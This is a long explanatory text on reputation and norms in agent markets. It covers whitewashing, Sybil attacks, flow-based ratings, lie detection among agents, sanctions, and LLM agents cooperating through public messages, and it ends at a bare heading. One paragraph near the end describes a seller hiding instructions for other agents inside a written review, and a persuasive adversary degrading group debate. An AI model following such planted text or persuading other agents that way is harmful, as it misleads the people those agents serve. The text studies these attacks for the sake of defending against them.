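In the earlier market example, a seller gains 10 by cheating on one order and earns a premium of 1 on every later order as long as its name is good. If a new name is free and buyers treat strangers as well as they treat established sellers, the seller can cheat one buyer after another under new names and gain 10 each time.

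A new name has to cost about 10 to stop this. Buyers cannot tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so honest newcomers have to pay the 10 as well. A seller that wants to fill only five orders would earn back only 5 in premiums, so it might stay away. If a cheat could gain 100 on some jobs, a name would have to cost about 100, unless buyers did not give those jobs to new sellers.

Newcomers could also pay by working for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller that forgoes the premium on its first 15 orders gives up slightly more than 10. This works only if the early orders are too small to be worth stealing, or if buyers pay for them after checking the work. Otherwise a cheat could rob its first customer under each name and switch to a new name before the second order.

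Friedman and Resnick asked in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999) whether a cleverer convention could spare the honest newcomers. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind the name.

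If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by all cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and newcomers get full cooperation from the start. If names are free, that punishment fails because the offender can return as a newcomer. A convention of "paying dues" still works, in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. Over a lifetime, a player loses about half of what one round of mutual cooperation earns. The average payoff falls by α ÷ (2 − α), where α is the probability that a player leaves after each round. The loss is 5 per cent if players stay for ten rounds on average and 11 per cent if they stay for five.

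Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable convention does noticeably better than letting established players cheat newcomers. An established player will cheat and change its name unless it expects more from the next round than a newcomer does, by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once. Letting it cheat newcomers creates that gap with the least waste, because established players gain part of what newcomers lose. Any other convention that keeps players honest requires at least as much cheating overall.

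Welcoming newcomers unless somebody cheated in the previous round would rarely spare them in a large population, because somebody slips up in almost every round. The rule seems fairer than always penalizing newcomers because it penalizes them only when one of them might be the culprit.

In real markets, newcomers' dues take various forms. Some eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but shipped immediately to buyers with a record. When people traded Magic cards online, the partner without a reputation had to send their card first.

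A cash fee has the advantage that the market can return the money to its members or give it to charity. But because people value money differently, a fee high enough to deter some can keep others out. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a unit of money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. By their formulas, the fee has to be about 111 to deter the wealthy from cheating and re-registering. A poor player earns at most 10 from an average stay, so would never join.

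### One name for life

Friedman and Resnick preferred free names that cannot be replaced. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues one "once-in-a-lifetime" name per person for a given market. Ordinary names remain available, but everyone treats their holders as cheats, so anyone who wants business takes the lifetime name. Newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before others trust them, because a holder who cheats cannot come back with a clean record.

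The intermediary does not need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain how this works with an envelope and carbon paper. A player types the new name on a letter, puts it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. After checking that this person has not applied before, the intermediary signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The player then takes out the letter and shows it to the market as a certificate. In the electronic version, the player multiplies a new cryptographic key by a random number before sending it, and removes the number after the intermediary has signed. The player should wait before using the name, since the intermediary could otherwise connect the latest applicant with the latest arrival.

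Somebody has to decide how widely a name applies. If a single name covers every auction site, a cheat's record follows it to all of them, but anyone can also link a person's activities across those sites. People can still get extra names by borrowing other people's identities, which takes some effort. With software agents, the lifetime name would have to belong to the principal, because an operator can make unlimited copies of a program.

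### Can agents check that names are distinct?

The scheme depends on an intermediary that everybody trusts. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why it is hard to do without one. An agent on a network receives messages under different names but never sees the parties who send them. Without an authority, it can either test each name itself or rely on endorsements made under names it has already accepted.

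An agent can check that two names belong to different parties by setting a task that one party could not perform under both names. Douceur considers tests based on three scarce resources. The agent could accept only names that reply within a short time, require each name to store a large amount of incompressible data, or give each name a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, so a party with 10,000 times that participant's resources can pass it under 10,000 names.

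Unless all names take the test at the same moment, a party can pass it under one name, free its resources and reuse them to pass under any number of others. Storage tests are a partial exception because the agent can keep asking for samples of the data, but honest participants would then have to keep most of their storage full of test data.

Vouching makes matters worse. Suppose an agent accepts any name that five accepted names vouch for. A single party with six times the resources of the weakest participant can get five names accepted, then use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If the honest agents run their tests at different times, even the weakest participant can present a different name to each group of five. In a population of 1,000 honest agents, it can get 200 names, each vouched for by five honest agents.

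Douceur concluded that a large system without an authority cannot exclude Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. Some systems that seem to do so rely on a hidden authority. For example, a network that identifies machines by their Internet addresses depends on the organisations that assign those addresses, and a change in how they assign them can break the network's defences.

Tests can still make names expensive. If each name requires solving a puzzle that takes one cent's worth of computing, 10,000 names cost $100, which may stop a prankster but not somebody who expects to steal $1,000. Tests can also rely on physical presence, another scarce resource. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) mentions "pseudonym parties", at which people prove in person that they are distinct. If all the parties take place at the same time, they meet Douceur's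 timing condition, because nobody can attend two. But somebody still has to run the parties, and they don't limit how many agents one attendee operates.

### Scores that treat every agent alike

A designer who cannot limit the number of names can try to make extra names worthless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric score can do this, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports and not on who the agents are, so two agents who swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores. PageRank is symmetric.

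An attacker can exploit the symmetry by copying the whole market. Suppose there are 100 agents, and T has the highest score. The attacker registers 100 new names and makes their reports about one another match those of the real agents. The record now contains two identical markets, with a T in each. The calculation uses only the pattern of reports, so it must give both Ts the same score, and the attacker owns one of them. According to Loiseau's lecture course *Network Economics* (2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one name.

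The copy does not fool a buyer that starts from its own dealings, because that buyer has traded with the real T, or with somebody who has, and has no connection to anyone in the copied market. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric scores, which can start from one agent's viewpoint, are Sybil-proof.

However, a personal starting point is not enough to make a score Sybil-proof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can exploit even a personal version of PageRank with a single Sybil. The attacker and the Sybil report a huge amount of work for each other and trap the random walker, like the colluding pair in the EigenTrust example. A Sybil-proof score therefore also has to limit how much trust can enter the attacker's group.

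### Maximum flow

One such score treats trust like water in a network of pipes. If A trusts B up to 10, a pipe with a capacity of 10 runs from A to B. A's score for an agent is the largest amount that can flow from A to that agent through all the pipes at once.

Suppose A trusts B up to 10 and C up to 15, and C trusts B up to 10. Then 10 can flow to B directly and another 10 through C, so B's score is 20. Suppose also that B is an attacker who creates 1,000 Sybils and connects them with pipes of capacity 1,000. Water from A can reach the Sybils only through the two pipes that lead to B. A set of pipes that separates the source from the target is called a cut, and the flow cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. None of the 1,000 Sybils can therefore score more than 20, and the attacker can raise that limit only by getting an honest agent to trust it more.

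By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the narrowest cut, so the score never understates what the pipes can carry.

Loiseau distinguishes between preventing an attacker from raising its score and preventing it from climbing the ranking. Maximum flow does only the first. Suppose A trusts X up to 5 and Y up to 1, and X trusts Y up to 5. Y scores 6 and X scores 5. If X withdraws its trust in Y, Y's score falls to 1 and X ranks first. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path from A, prevents this because X can break only paths that run through it, and it already ranks above any agent whose shortest path does so. However, PathRank uses only one path to each agent, so it ignores everyone else who trusts that agent.

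Stannat and colleagues point to a more serious gap. The cut limits each name's score separately, so all 1,000 Sybils can score 20 at once. If A will risk 20 on any agent with that score, the attacker can collect 20,000.

SybilGuard applies similar reasoning to social networks, where a link stands for trust between two people. It assumes that honest members are well connected with one another and that few of them have links to the attacker, who can create any number of accounts but cannot easily get honest members to link to them. Under these assumptions, a short random walk from an honest member will seldom reach a fake account. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat defences of this kind. The assumption that few honest members have links to the attacker fails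 if members accept friend requests from strangers.

### Payments as links

Software agents have no friendships to serve as links in a trust network, so *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses their payments to suppliers instead. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service on the spot. When a program requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price and the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required". The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. Most buyers pay in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep a steady value) worth one US dollar.

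Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made 66 million x402 payments to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

An attacker can easily fake payments to itself by moving money between its own wallets, which costs only the transaction fee. That fee averaged 1.7 cents. If the attacker pays somebody else's provider, it loses the whole payment. Anduin uses this difference.

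Suppose the pump firm's agent has paid a dictionary service and now needs a translator. Another buyer has paid both the dictionary service and translator T. This gives a three-step route from the pump firm to the dictionary service, then to the other buyer, then to T. Each step's capacity equals the payments between its two parties, and Anduin uses only three-step routes.

Ramji and colleagues compute T's rating from these routes in three ways. Say the pump firm has paid the dictionary $4, one other buyer has paid the dictionary and T $8 each, and another has paid them $1 each.

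- **Maximum flow** gives T a rating of 4, because only $4 can leave the pump firm.
- **Summed flow** treats each of the other buyers separately, as if each could use the full $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so the rating is 5.
- **Amplified flow** multiplies the pump firm's $4 by the number of other buyers, here two, and lets them share the result. The first buyer can then contribute its full $8, and the rating is 8.

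For all three, Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker that pays m dollars to other people's providers cannot push its own provider's rating above m, however many names it creates. Every route to the attacker's provider passes through a buyer that has paid it. If all those buyers are Sybils, each must also have paid a provider that the pump firm uses. These payments form a cut with total capacity m, and anything the Sybils pay the attacker's provider lies behind that cut.

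The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider. Ramji and colleagues reason that such a payment would reflect real service. The theorem therefore protects against invented customers, but not against a seller that serves its first customers well so that it can cheat later ones. Those first customers are honest buyers, and their payments raise the seller's rating at no cost.

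The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. The two more generous ratings, summed and amplified flow, depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose the attacker sells the pump firm $1 worth of real service, then creates 1,000 Sybils, each of which pays $1 to that service and $1 to a second provider that the attacker also owns. The attacker keeps all the money except about $34 in fees. By the definitions above, the second provider gets a rating of 1,000 under summed or amplified flow, but only 1 under maximum flow, because maximum flow can never exceed what the buyer has spent.

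### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings using payments from the 90 days before 21 June 2026 and buyers' behavior in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, 813 next tried a provider that was new to them and already had at least two customers. These buyers had an average of about 381 candidates each. The researchers counted how often a rating ranked the buyer's chosen provider first. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get its own provider to the top of the lists.

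They compared the three flow ratings with simpler rules. The standard similarity rule, the kind that shops use to recommend products, counts how many buyers with a supplier in common have paid the candidate. The flow ratings in the table measure payments in dollars plus fees.

| Rating | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place, all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-ten place, all 813 | Cost of first place, largest buyer only |
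|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | – |
| Money spent by similar buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | – |
| Similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $1.86 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $289 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $291 |

Amplified flow predicted choices about as well as the similarity rule and was 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Plain maximum flow was secure but of little use, because it gave several candidates the same score for 78 per cent of the buyers. Counting customers made first place very expensive for an attacker, who had to overtake the most popular provider in the market, but a place in the top ten cost only $848.

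The test measures how well the rating predicted whom a buyer would pay, not whether the buyer got good service. A provider that many agents use out of habit would rank high even if its work was poor. The test also covers fewer than 1 per cent of the buyers, since most of the others made no further payments in those 30 days.

The $8,259 amounts to a fifth of what the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. Whether that deters an attacker depends on what it could earn from first place. At one cent per payment, it would have to attract more than 800,000 payments to recover its costs. A more selective attacker would target the largest buyer, which spent $12,612 in the same period, and pay $291, or 2.3 per cent of that. The real cost may be lower than these figures, because the attacker may have a use for the services it buys.

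Ramji and colleagues got their most accurate predictions, ranking 25.5 per cent of the chosen providers first, when they counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider rather than the amount paid. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay fees. They left this version out of their cost comparison because they could not estimate the cost of waiting in money.

Anduin shows no ratings to a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can rate a provider for a buyer only after someone who shares a supplier with that buyer has paid the provider. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list. New providers are in the same position as Friedman and Resnick's newcomers. A whitewasher gains nothing from a fresh name because the name has no rating, but an honest newcomer has no rating either. Agents that pay from the same wallet also share a single history.

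The researchers did this work at Circle, which issues USDC and so has an interest in agents paying one another this way. But the payments are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

### Limiting the money at risk

Anduin ranks providers but does not limit how much a buyer can lose to them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sets such a limit with a contract, a program on a blockchain that checks every payment before it goes through. The contract keeps a network of trust capacities like the one between A, B and C. It admits a payment only if the paths from the buyer to the seller have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service. A positive or neutral report frees the capacity, and a negative report destroys it.

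The reservation closes the gap that Stannat and colleagues described. In the example, honest agents extend a total of 20 to the attacker. If A pays 20 to one Sybil, no capacity is left to pay any of the other 999. Zhang and colleagues define exposure as the money that honest buyers could lose to malicious sellers. They tested the system with up to 10,000 Sybils on a network derived from Ethereum transactions, and exposure stayed within the limit.

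The limit applies to payments still awaiting a report. If the pump firm's agent accepts a garbled manual and reports that all is well, the capacity becomes free again, and the seller can cheat another buyer before the Finnish customer complains. Over time, total losses can exceed 20.

An attacker can also abuse negative reports by posing as a buyer, routing payments through honest agents and complaining about good service, which destroys capacity that honest buyers need. Zhang and colleagues make this attack expensive by giving a buyer capacity towards honest agents only when it pays honest sellers and reports positively on them. Each false complaint uses up some of that capacity. They also limit the length of a path. If a path can have at most four links, every dollar the attacker has paid to honest sellers lets it destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest agents.

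Admitting a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, several times the median x402 payment, so the system makes more sense for a pump manual than for a one-cent query. The first capacity has to come from agents that everyone presumes honest, much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new seller pays one of them a fee for its first link, so honest newcomers pay for entry here too.

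## How do reputation and norms work together?

Jason Heard and Rob Kremer (2006), in *Practical Issues in Detecting Broken Social Commitments*, explain why agents need norms with a comparison like this one. In an auction, one bidder outbids a rival. Another lies to the rival, saying the item is worthless, so that the rival will bid less. Both bidders harm the rival, but only the second breaks the auction's rules. If losing bidders gave both of them bad ratings, the scores would penalize competition as well as lying.

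A norm separates a breach from a mere disappointment. It does not make anyone comply, though, and in a decentralised system there may be nobody who can collect a fine. Reputation then supplies the sanction, without which the norm would be only a request. (The leading eight are norms too, but they govern how observers judge an act.)

*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues) distinguishes regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, from regulation, which leaves agents able to break a norm but gives them reasons not to. An electronic institution that blocks an invalid bid uses regimentation. But no platform can force a seller to ship goods or a buyer to be satisfied with them, so trade also needs regulation.

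### How L.I.A.R. detects lies

Before agents can punish a breach, somebody has to notice it. Muller and Vercouter (2005), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Agent Communications with a Reputation Model*, object that most reputation models skip this step. Their own model, known as L.I.A.R., enforces a norm about honest messages. In their example, agents share cinema listings over a peer-to-peer network. Agent 6 tells agent 4 that *Shrek* is on at the Méliès at 7 pm. Agent 4 tells agent 1 that it is not on at the Méliès, perhaps to help a rival cinema. The model deals with this in five steps:

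1. Every message creates a public commitment, a record of who told whom what, when, and for how long the statement holds. The record also shows whether the commitment is still active or whether the sender has cancelled it.
2. An agent that sees some of these messages checks them for contradictions. Agent 4 breaks the norm if it tells two agents opposite things, or if it passes on the opposite of what it accepted from somebody else.
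3. The observer sends agent 4 copies of the contradictory messages. Agent 4 can clear itself by producing a message that cancelled one of the statements before it made the other.
4. If agent 4 cannot do so, the observer treats it as a liar and lowers its reputation. It can also forward the evidence, or just its verdict, to other agents.
5. Agents that distrust agent 4 reject its later messages. It can keep sending them, but nobody acts on them.

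The first step uses only what an outsider can observe, so it doesn't require knowing what agent 4 believed. This suits an open system, where agents generally can't inspect each other's beliefs. The norm also lets agents change their minds, as long as they withdraw the old statement first.

An accused agent can also point to its source. Suppose agent X hears conflicting claims from V and Y. Y shows that it was repeating a message from W, and W shows that it got the information from V. V has therefore told X one thing and W the opposite. *Using Social Commitments to Control the Agents' Freedom of Speech* (Muller and Vercouter, 2006) describes a version in which the messages are digitally signed, so V cannot deny having sent its own.

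In L.I.A.R., reputations run from −1 to +1, with a separate value, "unknown", for newcomers. Each agent keeps several reputations for the same target and consults them in order of reliability: those based on its own exchanges, on messages forwarded by others, on other agents' verdicts, and finally on its general readiness to trust. It moves on only if a value is unknown or falls between two thresholds. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, a value of 0.2 from its own exchanges would send the agent on to forwarded messages, where a value of −0.7 would make it reject the target's message. FIRE averages its sources, whereas in L.I.A.R. hearsay never outweighs clear first-hand evidence.

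L.I.A.R. detects contradictions, so it misses a falsehood that nobody contradicts. If agent 4 gave everyone the same wrong time and no better-informed agent compared information with the others, agent 4 would pass as honest. In the translation market, the model could catch a seller that tells one buyer a human checks every manual and tells another that no human is involved, but it could not detect a garbled Finnish translation. The model also treats a contradiction caused by a software fault as a lie if the faulty agent cannot resolve it.

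Accusers can also lie. Signatures make evidence hard to forge, but a verdict passed on without the messages behind it is an unsupported claim. Muller and Vercouter suggest applying lie detection to these reports too, but leave this for later work. Neither paper tests the model, so they do not show how many lies it catches or how often it condemns an honest agent.

### Global rules and local conventions

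*A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) tests a norm that agents enforce through reputation. It distinguishes two kinds of norm, adapting a theory by the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. Rules apply to the whole system, come from an authority and carry a stated sanction. Conventions hold within a group because its members expect one another to follow them, and each member decides for itself how to react to a breach.

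Grizard and colleagues' rule for a file-sharing network is that an agent must pass on its neighbours' search queries. This uses the agent's computing time and mainly benefits others, so a selfish agent would rather not do it. The researchers rejected fines because a decentralised system has no way to make an agent pay. Instead, an agent that breaks the rule loses reputation.

Each agent has a controller, a separate program that watches its messages. Agents must pass on queries unless they come from untrusted neighbours. When an agent breaks this rule, its controller requests that the sending neighbour's controller lower the agent's reputation. Agents can look up their neighbours' reputations through their own controllers and drop those that score badly. Without the exception for untrusted neighbours, agents would lose reputation for shunning an offender, which is the flaw in image scoring.

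The simulated network had 50 agents, each with two to five neighbours. Reputations started at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing on a query added 0.01, failing to do so subtracted 0.02, and agents dropped any neighbour whose reputation fell below 0.5. After five rounds of good behaviour, one agent began to ignore half the queries it received. Its neighbours started dropping it around round 9. By round 11 it received no files, and by round 12 nobody passed on its queries.

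The exclusion was permanent, because an agent without neighbours has no queries to pass on and so cannot regain its reputation. Grizard and colleagues note that a more forgiving version could let it do so. The settings also allow moderate cheating. A breach lowers an agent's reputation by twice as much as compliance raises it, so an agent that passes on more than two thirds of the queries gains reputation on average. If the offender had ignored a quarter of them instead of half, it would probably have stayed in the network.

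The test had one offender, and no controller lied. Grizard and colleagues assume that a trusted third party supplies all the controllers, and suggest that Internet providers could host them. Although the punishment is decentralised, the monitoring therefore depends on a common authority, much as EigenTrust depends on its pre-trusted peers.

Grizard and colleagues describe conventions, which they had not yet implemented. A convention could, for example, set how far a query should travel. Agents looking for rare files want their queries to travel far, while agents looking for common files prefer less traffic. A controller would tell its agent when a neighbour broke the agent's convention, and the agent could then look for neighbours with similar preferences. Over time, the network should sort itself into groups that share conventions.

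### A late translation

Suppose the pump firm's agent writes to a seller on Monday, "Please translate this manual by noon on Friday," and the translation arrives on Saturday. The buyer must establish that a breach occurred before reporting it.

In *Flexible Conversations Using Social Commitments and a Performatives Hierarchy*, Kremer and Flores set out what each type of message commits an agent to. A request obliges the recipient to acknowledge it and reply, but only agreement commits it to doing the job. If the seller replied "agreed", it committed to the Friday deadline. If it replied "I could do it by Saturday" and the buyer sent the file without comment, the seller never promised Friday. An outsider can work this out from the messages, however the two agents are programmed.

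The seller may have written on Wednesday to say that it would be late. Heard and Kremer distinguish cancelling a commitment, which the seller does alone, from a release, which needs the buyer's consent. There is no breach if the buyer agreed to Saturday, but otherwise the seller is in breach once Friday noon has passed, despite the warning. L.I.A.R. is more lenient about cancellation because its norm concerns statements, and correcting a cinema time in advance does no harm. A seller that could cancel a promise at will would not really have promised anything. Still, a warning on Wednesday gives the buyer time to find another translator, so a market might reasonably set a smaller penalty for a breach with warning than for one without.

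Whether an excuse counts depends on how the norm is written. Grizard and colleagues' rules begin with a context that states when the duty applies, and this context can include exceptions. For example, the deadline might bind the seller only if the buyer delivered the source file on time. If the file was late, the seller could use the buyer's signed and dated message as evidence. A seller that blames a power cut has only its own word, and a norm that accepted such excuses would encourage sellers to invent them.

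A seller might also blame a subcontractor. Heard and Kremer allow an agent to delegate a commitment if the agent taking it over consents. In a market where agents can easily take new names, the buyer should have to consent too. Otherwise a seller could transfer every job running late to a new name, so that the bad report went to that name.

The buyer should complain to the seller first, as in L.I.A.R., because it may have missed a message. If the seller did break a market-wide rule, a report is useful to other buyers, and the buyer should attach the signed promise and the delivery time so that they can check it. If the seller broke only the buyer's own convention, say by delivering in the wrong font, the buyer can remember the breach without reporting it.

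A reputation report should also go on the record of the party responsible for the behavior. Noriega and colleagues compare a software agent to an accountant who prepares a client's government filing. The client is responsible for the filing unless the accountant broke the rules of accountancy. By the same reasoning, a selling agent's late delivery should go on the record of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. Otherwise, the principal could replace the agent and start again with a clean record.

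### Bad reports, fines and expulsion

An institution could deal with the late seller differently, by fining or expelling it. The three sanctions require different things:

| Sanction | Who applies it | What it requires | What the offender loses | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad report | Any agent | Lasting names and agents that heed the report | Some future business | Hard to undo once the report has spread |
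| Fine | An institution | A deposit or the power to collect | A sum set in advance | The institution can refund it |
| Expulsion | An institution that controls entry | Names that are hard to replace | All future business in that market | The institution can readmit the agent, but the lost orders are gone |

Fines are easier to match to the offence than bad reports, because the loss from a bad report depends on the seller's prospects. If delivering late saves a seller 2 and buyers can prove half of all late deliveries, a fine of 4 cancels out the gain. Now suppose a bad report permanently reduces a seller's premium from 1 to 0.9 per order. The seller loses 1.9 if its discount factor is 0.95, but only 0.1 if it is 0.5. Bad reports therefore cost established sellers the most and hardly affect those that plan to leave.

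A fine also comes with a reason, whereas a seller whose buyer quietly goes elsewhere may not know that it broke a norm. If it doesn't know, it cannot learn from the sanction or dispute it.

Grizard and colleagues' objection to fines is somewhat weaker if sellers pay a deposit before they start. A program on a blockchain could hold the money and deduct the fine. The program could easily check whether a file arrived by noon, but somebody would still have to judge whether the Finnish text made sense.

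Without an institution, agents can also try to expel an offender if enough of them refuse to deal with it. Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2006) simulated a distributed mechanism for this in *Friends No More*. It could not always exclude offenders completely, but it substantially reduced the number of their victims. This may be enough for a buyer that wants protection, but an institution that controls entry can also shut out an offender that some members would still trade with.

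### A court that cannot collect

Courts and reputation can also divide the work. In a 1990 paper on medieval trade, the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a private judge, the law merchant, who keeps records and settles disputes but has no power to seize anything. Traders meet a new partner each time, and each trade goes as follows:

1. Before trading, each side can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
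2. They trade, and either side may cheat.
3. A cheated trader can take the case to the judge, at some cost, but only if it paid for the check beforehand.
4. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the judge records an unpaid judgment, and later partners who check the record will not deal honestly with the cheat.

Suppose an honest trade is worth 1 to a seller, the fee is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying in good standing is then worth 0.9 × 19, or 17.1, so the seller will pay any award up to that amount to keep it. If the seller can gain 10 by cheating, an award of at least 10 removes the incentive to cheat. The award must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, so an award of 12 would work if complaining costs less than 12. If the seller could gain 50 by cheating, no award would work, because deterrence would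 require an award of at least 50 and the seller would rather lose its good standing than pay that much.

The third step gives traders a reason to pay for the check. A trader that skips it cannot complain afterwards, so its partner can cheat it safely. The fees fund the judge. Each trader needs to ask only one question about one partner. Because the judge hears both sides before recording anything, the record should contain fewer careless or false complaints than a collection of ratings. The system requires everyone to trust the judge and traders to keep the same names over time.

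Milgrom, North and Weingast meant their model to describe the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed its account of the fairs in 2012, arguing that public authorities with coercive powers enforced contracts there. This weakens the model as history, but its logic does not depend on the fairs.

### When the norm is bad

All these arrangements can enforce a bad norm as effectively as a good one. Suppose a seller notices that the Portuguese pump manual gives a dangerously high pressure limit and asks the buyer about it, which delays the job by a day. Most buyers in the market expect translators to translate what is on the page without asking questions, so the buyer gives the seller a bad report. The report is truthful, and the seller's lower score correctly predicts that the seller will annoy other buyers. If the seller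 needs their orders, it will learn to copy such errors without asking about them.

The condition that makes honesty profitable also applies to norms. A seller does better by meeting buyers' expectations, whatever they are, if it would lose more than it gains by departing from them. More generally, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that almost any behaviour can become stable, even one that benefits nobody, if members of a group punish both offenders and members who fail to punish them.

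eBay's early ratings are a real example. Sellers who retaliated against complaints were in effect enforcing a norm that buyers should keep quiet.

One reply is that a market should enforce only norms it can justify, such as those its members have debated and adopted. This could work for rules. Noriega and colleagues allow for regulations that participants decide on democratically, and for norms about changing or revoking them. But nobody formally adopts a convention, so nobody has to defend it before it takes hold. A vote may not help either if the people who suffer from a norm have no part in the vote, as with the people who will operate the pump in Finland, who are not members of the translation market.

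Appeals are another possible safeguard. In L.I.A.R., an accused agent can dispute the facts, for example by showing that it withdrew a statement in time. The translator in the example can't dispute the facts, because the manual was late, so it would need a judge with the power to set the norm aside. That judge could clear the official record but could not make buyers order from the translator. Correcting the record is enough in the law merchant model, because traders know nothing about a new partner except what the judge tells them. If buyers also talk to one another, a successful appeal may change little.

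A market could also make its ratings contestable by requiring each report to name the norm and include the evidence, and publishing the seller's answer next to it. Another buyer could then read that the seller delivered a day late because it had queried a safety limit, and might count this in the seller's favour. L.I.A.R. already lets an agent forward either the messages themselves or only its verdict. An agent that receives only a lower score also adopts the norm behind it, whereas the messages would let it apply its own norms.

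Contestable ratings seem the most practical of these remedies, because they need neither a vote nor a judge. They take more effort to read than a number, and sellers could use their answers to intimidate critics, as they did on eBay. Such ratings also help only if some buyers disagree with the norm. Those buyers could give the careful translator enough work to stay in business, much as Grizard and colleagues expect agents with similar conventions to find one another. If every buyer objects to questions, publishing the reason for the delay will only confirm that the translator asks them. Someone outside the market, such as a safety regulator, would then have to change the norm.

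## Do language-model agents keep one another honest through reputation?

The agents in FIRE and TRAVOS exchange numbers. Language-model agents, which rely on a large language model to plan, use tools and act, can also exchange reasons, such as why a translation arrived late.

False reports are also more dangerous in free text, because a well-argued accusation can persuade other agents, while an invented rating of 0.1 can only lower an average. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points. It also advises agents to treat text from outside tools as untrusted, because the text may contain instructions that they would follow. A seller could hide such an instruction in a written review of a competitor, but not in a numerical rating.

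Language-model agents may cooperate in an experiment because of their training rather than the reputation system. They have learned from human writing about promises, gossip and revenge, and their developers have trained them to be helpful. One way to separate these causes is to test the same model with and without the reputation system, and in games where cooperation does not benefit the agent.

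### Public messages in five tones

An early experiment left this question open. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game over several generations, and the strategies of the most successful agents influenced the next generation. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, though results varied between runs of the same model. Zhu and colleagues object that the agents got information about one another's dealings from a central source, and that the game had a known end, so a self-interested agent had no reason to help.

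Their own system, ALIGN, gives agents only the information that recipients of help choose to publish. After each round, the recipient picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words about the donor. Zhu and colleagues call this gossip, but every message goes into a permanent log that all agents can read, so it works more like a public review site.

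The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. It did not tell the agent to cooperate, but it pointed out that the message about the agent might affect how others treated it later. In the main test, nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 unit to give the recipient 5. Each pair met once, and each agent was the donor four times. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. The runs stopped after 36 rounds, but the agents were told that the game would go on indefinitely, except in the runs reported in the third column of figures.

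| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, known last round | 0 or 1, agreed meaning | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
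| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 19% |

The public messages increased cooperation for all eight models. Since no pair met twice, agents had no other way to learn about a partner. Six of the models did not cooperate at all without the messages, so for those six the effect cannot come from a general habit of helping.

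### Models that calculate and models that help anyway

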